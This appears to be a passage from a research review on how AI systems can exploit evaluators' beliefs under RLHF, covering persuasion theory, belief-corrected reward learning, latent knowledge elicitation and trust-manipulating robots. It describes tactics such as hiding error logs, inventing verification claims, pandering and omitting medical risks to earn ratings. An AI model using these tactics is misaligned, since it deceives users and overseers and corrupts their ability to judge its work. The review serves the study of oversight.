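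Under the graded score that protected the café owner, the reward equals the receiver's belief. With a starting belief of 0.5, a single message still earns 0.5 on average, because this bias doesn't change the average belief. A sender with several messages can earn more. It first proves the truth to the receiver. If the truth is unfavourable, the belief falls to 0.25 and the sender stops. If it is favourable, the belief rises to 0.75, and the sender proves it again to raise the belief to 0.875. The average reward is then 0.5625, and it approaches 0.625 if the sender repeats the good news endlessly. Every statement the sender makes is true, but it repeats favourable truths and states unfavourable ones only once. Azrieli and Das found a more elaborate strategy that reaches 0.635 and showed that no strategy can exceed 0.75.

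In the prosecutor's case, Azrieli and Das set the judge's starting belief in guilt to 0.25. A rational judge would convict at most 50 per cent of defendants. A judge who moves only halfway to the rational belief is harder to persuade with one message, and convicts at most a third. But even proof of innocence leaves this judge's belief in guilt at 0.125, so the prosecutor can keep running tests and wait for results that wrongly point to guilt. No series of tests can achieve a conviction rate above 62.5 per cent. Azrieli and Das don't know the exact maximum, which is difficult to compute even in simple cases.

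Several messages can also help an honest sender. A receiver who updates very little may not become confident enough to act after one message, even a conclusive one. Repetition then moves the receiver's belief closer to the truth. Azrieli and Das show that this can benefit a sender with exactly the same interests as the receiver. A reward model that favours repetition is therefore not necessarily rewarding manipulation.

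In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2025) identifies which biases make timing matter. Under some regularity conditions, the sender is indifferent to timing in every situation exactly when the receiver's updating rule is divisible, meaning the receiver reaches the same belief whether the signals come together or one at a time. Even a large bias can meet this condition. For example, a receiver can consistently treat every new signal as stronger than it is without giving the sender any reason to split up the evidence.

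Underweighting the prior belief, which the previous section gave as one explanation of recency effects, fails the test. Kobayashi proves that it always lets the prosecutor gain from a second message, even if one of the two messages contains no information. Suppose the judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and, with each message, raises the prior odds of guilt to the power 0.9, which moves them closer to even. With one message, the maximum conviction rate is about 63 per cent. It rises to 65 per cent if an empty message comes first, and to 84 per cent if ten do, because each empty message weakens the judge's initial belief that the defendant is probably innocent. In a long session, an assistant's routine progress updates could likewise weaken an owner's well-founded initial doubt.

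This calculation makes the strong assumption that people discount their prior belief even when a message contains no information. It also assumes that the judge updates after each message. In the mock-trial experiments described earlier, people who judged the evidence in larger blocks showed no reliable order effect, so asking the judge for one considered judgement at the end may remove much of this opportunity.

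Azrieli and Das contrast these limited gains with Levy and colleagues' result that a sender with enough messages can produce practically any belief in a receiver who treats related messages as independent. For example, if 60 per cent of sound forecasts and 40 per cent of unsound ones pass a weak check, one pass should raise the café owner's belief from 0.30 to 0.39. If the assistant describes the same result in three ways and the owner counts three separate checks, it rises to 0.59. This may be a greater danger than the order of the messages for an evaluator reading a long transcript, because the evaluator often can't tell whether several reassuring findings come from the same spreadsheet.

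### Training as a substitute for commitment

The prosecutor's 60 per cent conviction rate depends on the judge's trust in the test result. If the prosecutor could say anything he liked, he would say "guilty" every time. The judge would then ignore him and always acquit, as *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) points out. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore assume that the sender commits in advance to an investigation and can't distort its result. They consider this reasonable where, for example, the law requires disclosure or researchers must register a clinical trial before it starts.

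Training can supply a similar commitment. Developers set a policy's behaviour before it meets a particular evaluator, and the finished policy applies the same habits in every conversation, even when a check comes out badly. Training selects those habits by their average reward over many cases, much as the prosecutor chooses a test by its average conviction rate. An evaluator who rates thousands of conversations with a fixed policy could learn how often the policy's checks pass unsound work.

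The analogy doesn't hold during training, because the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes. Suppose the reward model has learned from the café owners in the example that a reported pass earns approval and a reported failure doesn't. A policy that always reports a pass gets the full reward every time instead of 60 per cent of the time, so training reinforces the deviation that commitment is supposed to rule out. If developers then collect new ratings from owners who have noticed, those owners will disregard reported passes, and the next reward model will stop rewarding such reports. The result looks more like the judge who ignores the prosecutor. Only a process that selected policies for their success over many such rounds would favour one whose reports stayed informative enough for owners to keep relying on them.

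Commitment also doesn't restrain a policy if the evaluator doesn't know what the policy does. The judge's beliefs average out to 0.3 because the judge knows how often the test implicates innocent people. Suppose instead that the owner thinks only 10 per cent of unsound forecasts pass the assistant's check, when in fact they all do. After a pass, the owner believes with probability 0.81 that the forecast is sound, and so approves every forecast, although only 30 per cent are sound. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result is an upper bound on what a sender can gain from any form of communication with a rational receiver. The bound doesn't cover a receiver who is wrong about the sender, as evaluators of a newly trained model usually are.

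### When the evaluator compares two answers

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models an evaluator who must choose between the answers of two chatbots. One chatbot is grounded, meaning it has the data needed to answer. The other lacks the data and can only produce a plausible answer. The evaluator wants to select the grounded chatbot, and each chatbot receives a reward only if the evaluator selects it.

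The correct answer is a number drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The evaluator has a private estimate that is off by at most a known margin, so they can rule out any answer further from the estimate than that margin. If they can't rule out either answer and the grounded chatbot is truthful, they have no reason to prefer one over the other.

The ungrounded chatbot's best answer depends on how the evaluator handles these ties. With a margin of 0.5, an answer of 0 passes the evaluator's check half the time and an answer of 1 passes a quarter of the time. If the evaluator breaks ties by tossing a coin, the ungrounded chatbot wins 25 per cent of the time by answering 0 and 12.5 per cent by answering 1. It should therefore pander by giving the moderate answers that the evaluator is most likely to find plausible.

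The evaluator can remove this incentive by breaking ties in favour of the answer that was less likely in advance to seem plausible. Hörner and Onuchic calculate a rule under which the ungrounded chatbot wins about 21 per cent of the time whatever it says. An answer of 1 still survives less often than an answer of 0, but when it does, the evaluator selects it 83 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a surviving 0. The ungrounded chatbot then has no reason to pander, and the grounded one does best by telling the truth. The evaluator selects the grounded chatbot 79 per cent of the time.

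Neither an advance promise by the evaluator nor a longer debate between the chatbots could improve on this figure. The rule applies only when the two answers seem equally credible, so the evaluator never has to choose one that seems less credible. This makes the rule easier to keep than most safeguards against flattery.

But this result holds only if the evaluator has to choose a chatbot. If each chatbot's reward were instead the evaluator's degree of belief that it was the grounded one, equally plausible answers would have to receive equal rewards, as with the coin toss, and chatbots could again gain by pandering. The graded score that protected the café owner against selective testing is therefore the wrong reward here. A reward model that estimates the evaluator's beliefs and uses those estimates as the score could bring back pandering that the evaluator's own choices had discouraged.

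Reputation can also bring pandering back. If the evaluator starts out 60 per cent confident that a particular chatbot is the grounded one, but it is in fact ungrounded, that chatbot should avoid the most extreme third of the range and give safer answers. Trust from earlier messages could have the same effect. Pandering also returns if correct answers cluster tightly enough around the middle, or if the private estimate's errors vary more smoothly, so that it seldom rules out an answer completely.

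The model may not describe actual training well. In RLHF, the two answers often come from the same policy, with the same access to data, but in the model exactly one of the two speakers is better informed. Evaluators would also have to favour the less expected answer by the right amount. Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence that answers matching users' existing beliefs are favoured in human preference data, so developers could hardly count on evaluators to follow such a rule without instruction.

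### What conversational AI has achieved with the public

The theory gives limits, but experiments are needed to measure how much real people change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest so far, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again.

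Conversations were more persuasive than a single written message of about 200 words, by 41 per cent with GPT-4o and 52 per cent with GPT-4.5, or roughly three points on the scale. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' original effect remained. The order of the messages may not explain the advantage, because a conversation also contains more information and can respond to a person's particular objections. The experiment did not compare the same content in different orders.

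Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing the instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. In the most successful training method, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot sent the candidate reply with the highest prediction. This is close to the subject of this report, because the researchers deliberately used a model of a person's changing beliefs to influence that person. The method worked even though it chose one reply at a time.

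The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When they instructed GPT-4o to fill its arguments with facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Nobody had asked the model to lie, but it apparently kept making claims after it ran short of good evidence.

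The link between persuasion and unreliable detail is probably the finding that applies most to trained evaluators. An evaluator who can't check twenty claims about a café's accounts is in much the same position as a member of the public who can't check twenty claims about housing policy. If dense detail raises ratings, training will favour it, and some of the detail will be wrong.

The size and persistence of the effects transfer less well to evaluators. Participants gave an opinion on a political question, usually one with no correct answer, while an evaluator judges the quality of a piece of work. A person can change their mind about a policy without thinking any better of the chatbot that persuaded them, and people who reject a chatbot's political views can still trust its forecasts. Evaluators may also have written guidelines and checking tools, and may know the model's habits from hundreds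 of earlier conversations. But they may be tired or in a hurry, and they see far more of the model's output than a participant in a single conversation.

Like the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the experiments measured how far opinions moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. To test whether evaluators are vulnerable in the way that matters for training, researchers would have to give them work of known quality, vary only the earlier messages, and compare their ratings with those of people who knew what the assistant had done.

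## Correcting ratings for what the evaluator believed

A rating based on a false belief still contains information about what the evaluator wants. In the robotics case from the background, some evaluators gave good ratings to a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Ordinary training credits those ratings to what the hand did, so the hand learns to hover in front of the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré instead interpret such ratings according to what the evaluator believed. If a trainer knows that the evaluator believed the ball was grasped, the good rating shows that the evaluator likes grasping, and the trainer can reward real grasping.

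This is the strongest argument for modelling an evaluator's beliefs. If the café owner's ratings are used only to learn what the owner values, and the reward then depends on what really happened, the assistant gains nothing by inventing a bank check.

### The hidden error message

The mathematical basis for this idea comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Lang, Davis Foote and colleagues. In their model, the evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and not the full sequence of events, s. The evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability that each possible sequence lies behind that observation, and rates the observation by its expected value:

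Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

The return G(s) is the total value the evaluator would give to sequence s if they knew everything about it. Standard RLHF treats the rating as G(s), so it trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

When the evaluator's estimate for a sequence is above the true return, Lang and colleagues call the difference the overestimation error. When it is below, they call the difference the underestimation error. They then define two faults, each by comparison with a policy that is truly the best:

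- Deceptive inflation means that a policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and has a higher average overestimation error.
- Overjustification means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, but also a lower true return. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole of a weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

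They prove that if each sequence of events always produces the same observation, a policy that is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal must have at least one of these faults, compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select.

In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver for 1 point and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also install CUDA with error messages switched off, in which case a success still appears in the log but a failure doesn't. Hiding a failure subtracts another point, because the evaluator would object if they knew. So when the log shows only the driver, the agent either stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failed CUDA installation, for a return of −5.

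The table shows two cases. "Suspicion" is the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True return, 50% chance of success | Evaluator's estimate, 50% suspicion | True return, 10% chance of success | Evaluator's estimate, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
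| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 50 per cent, the agent should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but hiding them looks one point better to the evaluator. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. The problem disappears if the evaluator's suspicion exceeds five in six, because logging errors then looks best.

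Suspicion doesn't help when the installation will probably fail. The agent should then stop after the driver, but a suspicious evaluator takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The agent gets a better rating by attempting the installation anyway and leaving any errors visible, which is overjustification. A trusting evaluator would bring back the incentive to hide errors, and with these numbers no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. Telling evaluators to be more sceptical is therefore not a general solution.

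If the evaluator knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, their errors would cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions unrealistic.

### Working back from ratings to values

Suppose now that the developer knows the evaluator's beliefs, B. Each rating then gives an equation in the unknown returns, and the developer can look for returns that satisfy them all. Lang and colleagues prove that these equations determine the returns up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best, and a set of changes they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity contains every change to the returns that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. Returns that differ by such a change lead to the same ratings, so more feedback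 of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

The CUDA example has this problem. The success message is the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the ratings show only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 on average. Each is actually worth 11, but the ratings would fit just as well if a success with error messages on were worth 1 and a success with them off were worth 21. A developer who settled on those values would train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

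In another example, the ratings and the evaluator's beliefs together do determine the returns. An agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can also ask for a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. Ordinary RLHF trains the agent to skip NumPy if the evaluator is too ready to assume that no output means success, and to produce the long report if the evaluator is too sceptical. A reward corrected for the evaluator's beliefs leads the agent to install NumPy without the report, which is what the evaluator wants.

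Lang and colleagues tested each example in two settings with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four settings. The version that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs chose correctly in three. It failed in the CUDA setting with a 50 per cent chance of success, where the ambiguity left room for a wrong answer. The other CUDA setting also had this ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck. They also constructed a case in which some values that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. Belief correction can therefore do harm if a developer picks one of several sets of values that fit the ratings and treats it as the evaluator's real values.

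These experiments are a proof of concept. The researchers wrote the evaluator's beliefs themselves and gave them to the learning procedure, and the tasks involved a handful of possible sequences. With real evaluators, somebody would first have to find out what they believe.

### Features instead of complete histories

Nobody who reads a log file assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the ball was grasped or how simple a piece of code is. Each sequence of events contains each feature to some degree, and the evaluator likes or dislikes each feature to some degree. The true return multiplies these together and adds them up:

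return = Σ (actual strength of the feature) × (how much the evaluator likes it)

The evaluator, however, rates what they believe they saw. Lang and Forré call this rating the observation return:

observation return = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (how much the evaluator likes it)

Both formulas contain the same likes and dislikes. A developer who knows the believed strengths can work out these likes and dislikes from the ratings, then apply them to the actual strengths.

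One of the paper's examples concerns stories for a child who cares about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. A story with one unit of non-linearity and one of moral lessons gets a rating of 1, and one with three units of non-linearity and two of moral lessons gets a 4, so the child values non-linearity at 2 and moral lessons at −1. A scary story with a moral gets a 0, so scariness is worth 1. A story of rule-breaking with a moral gets a −3, so rule-breaking is worth −2. These four ratings are enough to predict the child's opinion of any other story.

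A belief model is complete if ratings leave no ambiguity about the returns. This holds if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed they saw. Evaluators can therefore make mistakes, as long as they sometimes recognise each feature that matters. Suppose an evaluator rates four pieces of code and believes that none contains a security hole, although one does. The ratings don't show whether the evaluator likes or dislikes security holes, so a reward function that rewards them fits perfectly. If the developer adds a fifth piece of code with a hole that the evaluator notices, the ambiguity disappears, even though the evaluator still misses the first hole. This requires the developer, but not the evaluator, to know that the evaluator missed that hole.

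### Covering the true model with an approximate one

Developers have no list of the features in an evaluator's mind, but Lang and Forré argue that they may not need one. An approximate belief model covers the true one if it can reproduce both the true returns and the evaluator's ratings for any values the evaluator might hold. If the approximate model is also complete, then any values in it that fit the ratings lead to the correct returns. However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one and may have more.

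They illustrate this with a hand that should press a button in a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from below and doesn't care how the scene is oriented. The developer's model distinguishes every position of hand and button. The evaluator doesn't make all these distinctions, but the developer's model still covers the evaluator's. Without further assumptions, the developer's model is ambiguous. A reward function could add a point for pressing in one arrangement and subtract a point for pressing in its mirror image, and no rating would reveal this, because the two look the same from below. The ambiguity disappears once the developer assumes that mirrored arrangements have the same value.

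For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the covering model from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. Such a model represents what it reads as a long list of numbers, and earlier research suggests that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers. The developer would need two versions of the model. The first reads what the evaluator saw and should represent it as the evaluator understood it. The developer fits weights that turn this version's numbers into the evaluator's ratings. The second version reads the full record of what happened, and the developer applies the same weights to its numbers to calculate the reward.

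In the café example, the first version would receive only the conversation, including the claim about the bank statements. The second would also receive the log of files the assistant had opened. If the weights have captured how much the owner values a real check, the reward for an invented check should fall once the model receives the log.

The hard part is giving the first version the evaluator's blind spots. If the evaluator only lacks information, the developer can hide the same information from the model. If the evaluator also understands less than the model does, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a copy from earlier in its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. The method depends on the model's internal numbers, which can still represent the truth when the model writes as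 a mistaken person would. The mathematics also fits direct ratings better than comparisons between two answers, which are more common. With comparisons, one of the guarantees no longer holds for foundation models.

The 2025 paper is theoretical and contains no experiments, and tests of the whole procedure are hard to find. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) makes some progress on modelling evaluators. It trains simulated users to produce a hidden evaluation, which can include a rating, a private thought and a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instruction. These simulators resembled real users more closely than ones that were only prompted. Training on hidden ratings alone produced the best feedback but the least realistic behaviour, while adding thoughts and other text made the simulators more realistic and their feedback somewhat worse. This suggests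 that developers can build useful models of an evaluator's state. But the 2026 paper recommends using the hidden information to train assistants, and an assistant that learns from hidden ratings is learning to win approval. Developers would still have to correct those ratings for the evaluator's mistaken beliefs.

### The four-message example, corrected

In the four-message example, if a developer removes only the carried-over impression, the two policies tie at 2.8, as they do under the memoryless model, because the false claim still makes the first message look better than it was. If the developer also replaces apparent quality with true quality, the honest policy wins by 2.8 to 2.1.

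The tie shows that the developer needs more than a good model of the owner's trust. They also need to know what the owner believed about the bank statements and whether anybody opened them, and they need some way to find the true quality of the first message, 0.3. The owner thought they were getting a real check, so their rating of that message shows how much they value one, but not how much they would mind an invented one. If the owner never suspects an assistant of inventing a check, the developer can't learn this from the ratings, just as the evaluator's opinion of security holes couldn't be learned from theirs.

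Neither paper covers the example completely. Lang and colleagues assume an evaluator who carries no state from one judgement to the next. They also leave aside systems that report their own actions to the evaluator. Their example is an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing, which closely resembles the invented bank check. Lang and Forré's framework is more flexible because an observation can be a whole session, so the owner's beliefs about message thirty may depend on message four. But an owner who rates a message generously out of goodwill isn't mistaken about any feature of it, so a developer would have to model that generosity separately.

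### Errors that a policy can exploit

A belief model is also learned, and a policy can exploit its errors. Suppose the owner values a message reporting a real check at 1.0 and one reporting an invented check at 0.3. They are 90 per cent sure that a detailed claim to have checked the accounts is true and 80 per cent sure of a brief one, so they rate the two messages at 0.93 and 0.86. The developer wrongly assumes that they were 80 per cent sure of the detailed claim and 85 per cent sure of the brief one. The only values that fit the ratings under those assumptions are 0.65 for a real check and 2.05 for an invented one. The corrected reward for inventing a check would therefore be about three times the reward for carrying one out.

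The errors in the belief model were at most ten percentage points, but they distorted the inferred values so much because the owner held almost the same belief about both messages. If the owner had been 90 per cent sure of one claim and 10 per cent sure of the other, and the developer had assumed 80 and 15 per cent, the inferred values would have been about 1.10 and 0.24, which are close to the true values.

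The robustness theorem of Lang and colleagues shows that if there is no ambiguity and the error in the belief model is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the belief model's error. The constant of proportionality can be very large when the ratings hardly respond to differences in what the evaluator values, as with the two similar claims. The theorem also limits how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one, even when that policy is optimised against the inferred returns. This is a stronger guarantee than most reward models have, but it requires the belief model to be nearly right about every possible observation, including those that no evaluator has yet seen.

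Training tends to produce such observations. A policy that is no longer rewarded for plain false claims may start using selective screenshots or misleading summaries, and the belief model has to predict how evaluators would interpret those. Lang and Forré point out that the setting changes twice, because the developer fits the inferred values to what evaluators saw but applies them to what happened, and then uses them to optimise a policy that behaves in new ways.

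How much this matters depends on how the developer makes the correction. In the two papers' method, the developer uses the evaluator's beliefs only to work out the evaluator's values. After that, the reward depends on the record of events, so a policy that deceives the evaluator in some new way gains nothing unless it also falsifies the record. A developer might instead predict a rating for each conversation and subtract the estimated effect of mistaken beliefs. This is simpler and doesn't require a full record, but the reward still depends on the evaluator's beliefs. In the four-message example, the false claim raises the shaping policy's total from 2.1 to 3.04. If the belief model missed more than 0.70 of that 0.94 increase, the policy would still score higher than the honest one, so training would favour the kinds of deception that the belief model misses.

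The record can also be incomplete. Lang and Forré assume that the final reward calculation has access to everything that happened, but acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in complex settings.

Another problem is that developers can collect some of the necessary data only by deceiving owners. They can learn what owners value without deception, for example by showing them a message plainly labelled as containing an invented check and asking how they would rate it. Lang and Forré's definition of an observation allows for such made-up scenarios. But to learn how readily owners believe an invented check, somebody has to show them one without the label, much as Akbulut and colleagues exposed participants to manipulative techniques. A policy in training could find new techniques much faster than researchers could run such studies. A model that predicted the results well would also be useful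 to a manipulator, just as Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model made chatbots more persuasive.

Ratings alone can't replace these studies, because a rating doesn't show how much of it came from the evaluator's beliefs and how much from their values. An evaluator who praises the hovering hand may think it is grasping the ball, or may know that it is hovering and like that. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without further assumptions, one can't infer from a person's choices both how they choose and what they value. Evidence about beliefs has to come from another source, such as asking evaluators what they think happened.

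### Asking the system what happened

A log can show whether the assistant opened the bank statements, but not whether the forecast's assumptions about next summer are reasonable. The assistant may be better placed to judge that than the owner or the developer. The developer could try to train a model to answer such questions truthfully, but belief correction would then depend on its answers.

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a system to report what it knows about things its overseers can't observe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts a distinction that Paul Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021 between a "direct translator", which reports what the system itself represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence they have. If someone asks about the invented bank check, a human simulator answers that the check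 took place, because the owner would think so. It contains the kind of belief model that a developer wants for correcting ratings, but it uses that model to answer with the owner's mistaken beliefs.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on a system's answers cannot reliably prevent this. They consider a system rewarded for matching the evaluator's best guess, and call a system that always gives that guess an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, every sufficiently capable system becomes an evaluation simulator, because an honest one would lose reward wherever the evaluator is wrong.

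Their other main theorem assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label simple code correctly but miss a subtle fault in code designed to mislead. An honest system and an evaluation simulator behave identically throughout training, so a method that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may produce either. The theorem does not give the probability of a bad outcome, and it does not rule out methods that choose between systems on other grounds, such as by inspecting their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

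Under these theorems, belief correction could reduce dishonesty from a certainty to a possibility. If the developer uses the belief model to find and correct the evaluator's mistakes, training no longer rewards the system for reproducing them. Mistakes outside the training data remain a danger, as do those the belief model misses.

The foundation-model proposal partly escapes the theorems because it reads a model's internal numbers rather than relying on its answers. But a similar problem can arise when the developer fits weights on those numbers. Suppose the numbers represent both whether a check took place and whether a reader would think it did. During fitting, the model has only the information the owner had, so the two features always agree, and the ratings fit equally well with the weight on either. When the model later reads the file log, the features can differ, and a reward based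 on what a reader would think still favours an invented check. In Lang and Forré's terms, such a model is incomplete. To make it complete, the developer would need to include examples in which the model can tell that an owner's belief is wrong when fitting the weights.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tells the model how good the oversight behind each training example was, and in deployment asks for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would approve. The oversight varies in quality across examples, and the method uses these differences between evaluators to separate what is true from what a particular evaluator can see. Since no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, the model has to extrapolate, and it could extrapolate to a very perceptive human who can still be fooled.

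## What agents have done when reward ran through a person or a grader

No available experiment directly compares a memoryless reward model with a state-tracking one. The closest are from robotics, where researchers gave a planner an explicit model of a person's trust and looked at how the planner used it. Experiments on language models use more realistic tasks, but most leave the evaluator's state out of the reward. In several, the evaluator judges single answers, so there is no earlier impression to carry over.

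### Robots that plan around a person's trust

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot and a person searching 15 sites for threats. At each site the robot scans first and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear. The person decides, goes in and finds out whether the advice was right. At a dangerous site, the team loses 110 points if the person enters without the gear and 61 if they wear it. At a safe site, the team loses 50 points if the person wears the gear, because it slows them down, and 6 if they don't.

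Trust is the probability that the person follows the advice. Guo and colleagues model it with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters tally the person's good and bad experiences. The person's trust is the good tally's share of the total. Advice that proves right adds 10 to the good tally, and advice that proves wrong adds 20 to the bad one, because failures affect trust more than successes do. With both tallies at 75, for example, one failure lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.44, while one success raises it only to 0.53. The robot tracks both tallies and plans its advice to get the best total score over the remaining sites.

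The researchers compared two assumptions about what people do when they don't follow the robot's advice. Under the first, people rely instead on a report they received before the mission. Under the second, which the researchers call reverse psychology, people do the opposite of what the robot recommends. The table gives average scores over 10,000 simulated missions in which the robot had accurate sensors and the person's trust started at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

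| Robot expects distrustful people to | They actually | Score, mission reward only | Final trust | Score, with trust bonus | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do the opposite | do the opposite | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
| do the opposite | ignore it | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| ignore it | ignore it | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |
| ignore it | do the opposite | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |

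A robot that expected reverse psychology, where people who distrust it do the opposite of what it advises, drove trust down from 0.33 to 0.22 by giving bad advice. Bad advice would probably lead a distrustful person to the right choice. When the advice proved wrong, the person's trust fell further, which made them more predictable at the next site. Always advising against its own best guess would have brought trust to about 0.21, so the robot seems to have done this at nearly every site. An honest robot, which is right about three times in four, would have ended at about 0.48, the same level the robot reached when it expected people to ignore it.

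Much of this bad advice raised the robot's reward immediately, so the robot wasn't necessarily giving it for the sake of later steps. The clearest sign of early shaping appears when trust is just above one half. Honest advice would then do slightly better at the current site, but the robot gives bad advice anyway, because failures change trust faster and the person's reaction becomes easy to predict sooner. At the last site, where the person's later trust no longer matters, the robot stops giving bad advice when honest advice would do better.

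Both robots had the same reward and the same model of how trust rises and falls, but only one manipulated the person. Modelling trust was therefore not enough to produce manipulation. The robot also needed a reason to prefer a distorted level of trust, and its assumption about how distrustful people behave provided one. If that assumption was wrong, the manipulation led to worse results, as the second row of the table shows.

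Guo and colleagues then added a bonus for advice that proves right and so increases trust, worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. They conclude that the bonus corrects the manipulation, but it does so mainly for people whose trust does not start too low. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63, the level an honest robot would reach, and lowered the score by only 3 points. When trust started at 0.33, it ended at 0.35, well short of the 0.48 an honest robot would reach, so the robot must still have given a lot of bad advice. The bonus is also safe only because these simulated people gain trust solely from correct advice. An invented bank check can also increase a café owner's trust, and a bonus for increasing that trust would then reward the invention.

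Those simulated people were learning how reliable the robot was. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), people instead have to learn the robot's objective. Suppose a person and a robot set a table in two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, though not at the same time. Both gain a point for every plate on the table at the end. In each round, each also loses points equal to the square of the number of plates they carry, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. If the person knows the robot's penalty for carrying, the robot carries all four plates and scores 2.4 points, while the person scores 4.

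If the person doesn't know those costs and assumes that the robot isn't trying to influence them, the robot brings one plate and then stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot, estimating its cost at 0.43 instead of 0.2, and fetches two plates. The robot earns 2.8 points and the person 2, and the table has three plates instead of four. A person with the same initial beliefs who understood that the robot might be influencing them would not be misled. But if their initial idea of the robot's costs were much vaguer, they would be misled even with that understanding.

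Influence of this kind does not always harm the person. In a second simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way. This convinced the person that the robot put a high weight on saving effort, so the person took over. Both scored better on their objectives than when the robot simply pushed. Losey and Sadigh describe the person as misled, but the person had at first greatly underestimated that weight, so at least part of the change in belief was a correction. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, this robot could do worse than simpler ones.

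Ten volunteers then balanced a pole on a simulated cart with a robot's help. In half the trials, the robot first tipped the pole over to get them more involved. The volunteers did become more involved, but the pole stayed upright for less of the time. Both robots had the goal of keeping the pole upright, but when asked whether this was the robot's goal, the volunteers gave an average answer of 3.45 on a seven-point scale for the manipulative robot and 5.60 for the ordinary one. They did not report understanding the manipulative robot significantly less well than the ordinary one. The researchers wrote the tipping rule by hand, so the study shows that people can be influenced in this way but not that a robot would learn to do it in training.

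Neither robot was rewarded according to a person's ratings. The person's beliefs mattered because they changed what the person did, whereas an evaluator's beliefs change the score directly. The planning problem is similar, but a planner starts with a model of the person, while a language model usually has to learn what works by trial and error.

### Language models rewarded with approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held conversations, and the researchers updated it using the best-rated conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated as negative ones. The ratings were the reward, with no separate model of the user's state. The chatbot had already had safety training and behaved well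 almost everywhere at first, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

One of the four tasks comes close to early shaping. A user asks for advice about doing something harmful, such as skipping a dose of the medicine that protects a transplanted organ. In the simulation, a user who does it has a pleasant experience and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made the user much more likely to go ahead. An early message raised later ratings by changing what the user did and felt, not by building trust in the chatbot. The researchers built this effect into their simulated users. The result shows that a chatbot can learn to find and exploit such an effect without a state-tracking reward model, but it doesn't show how common the effect is among real users.

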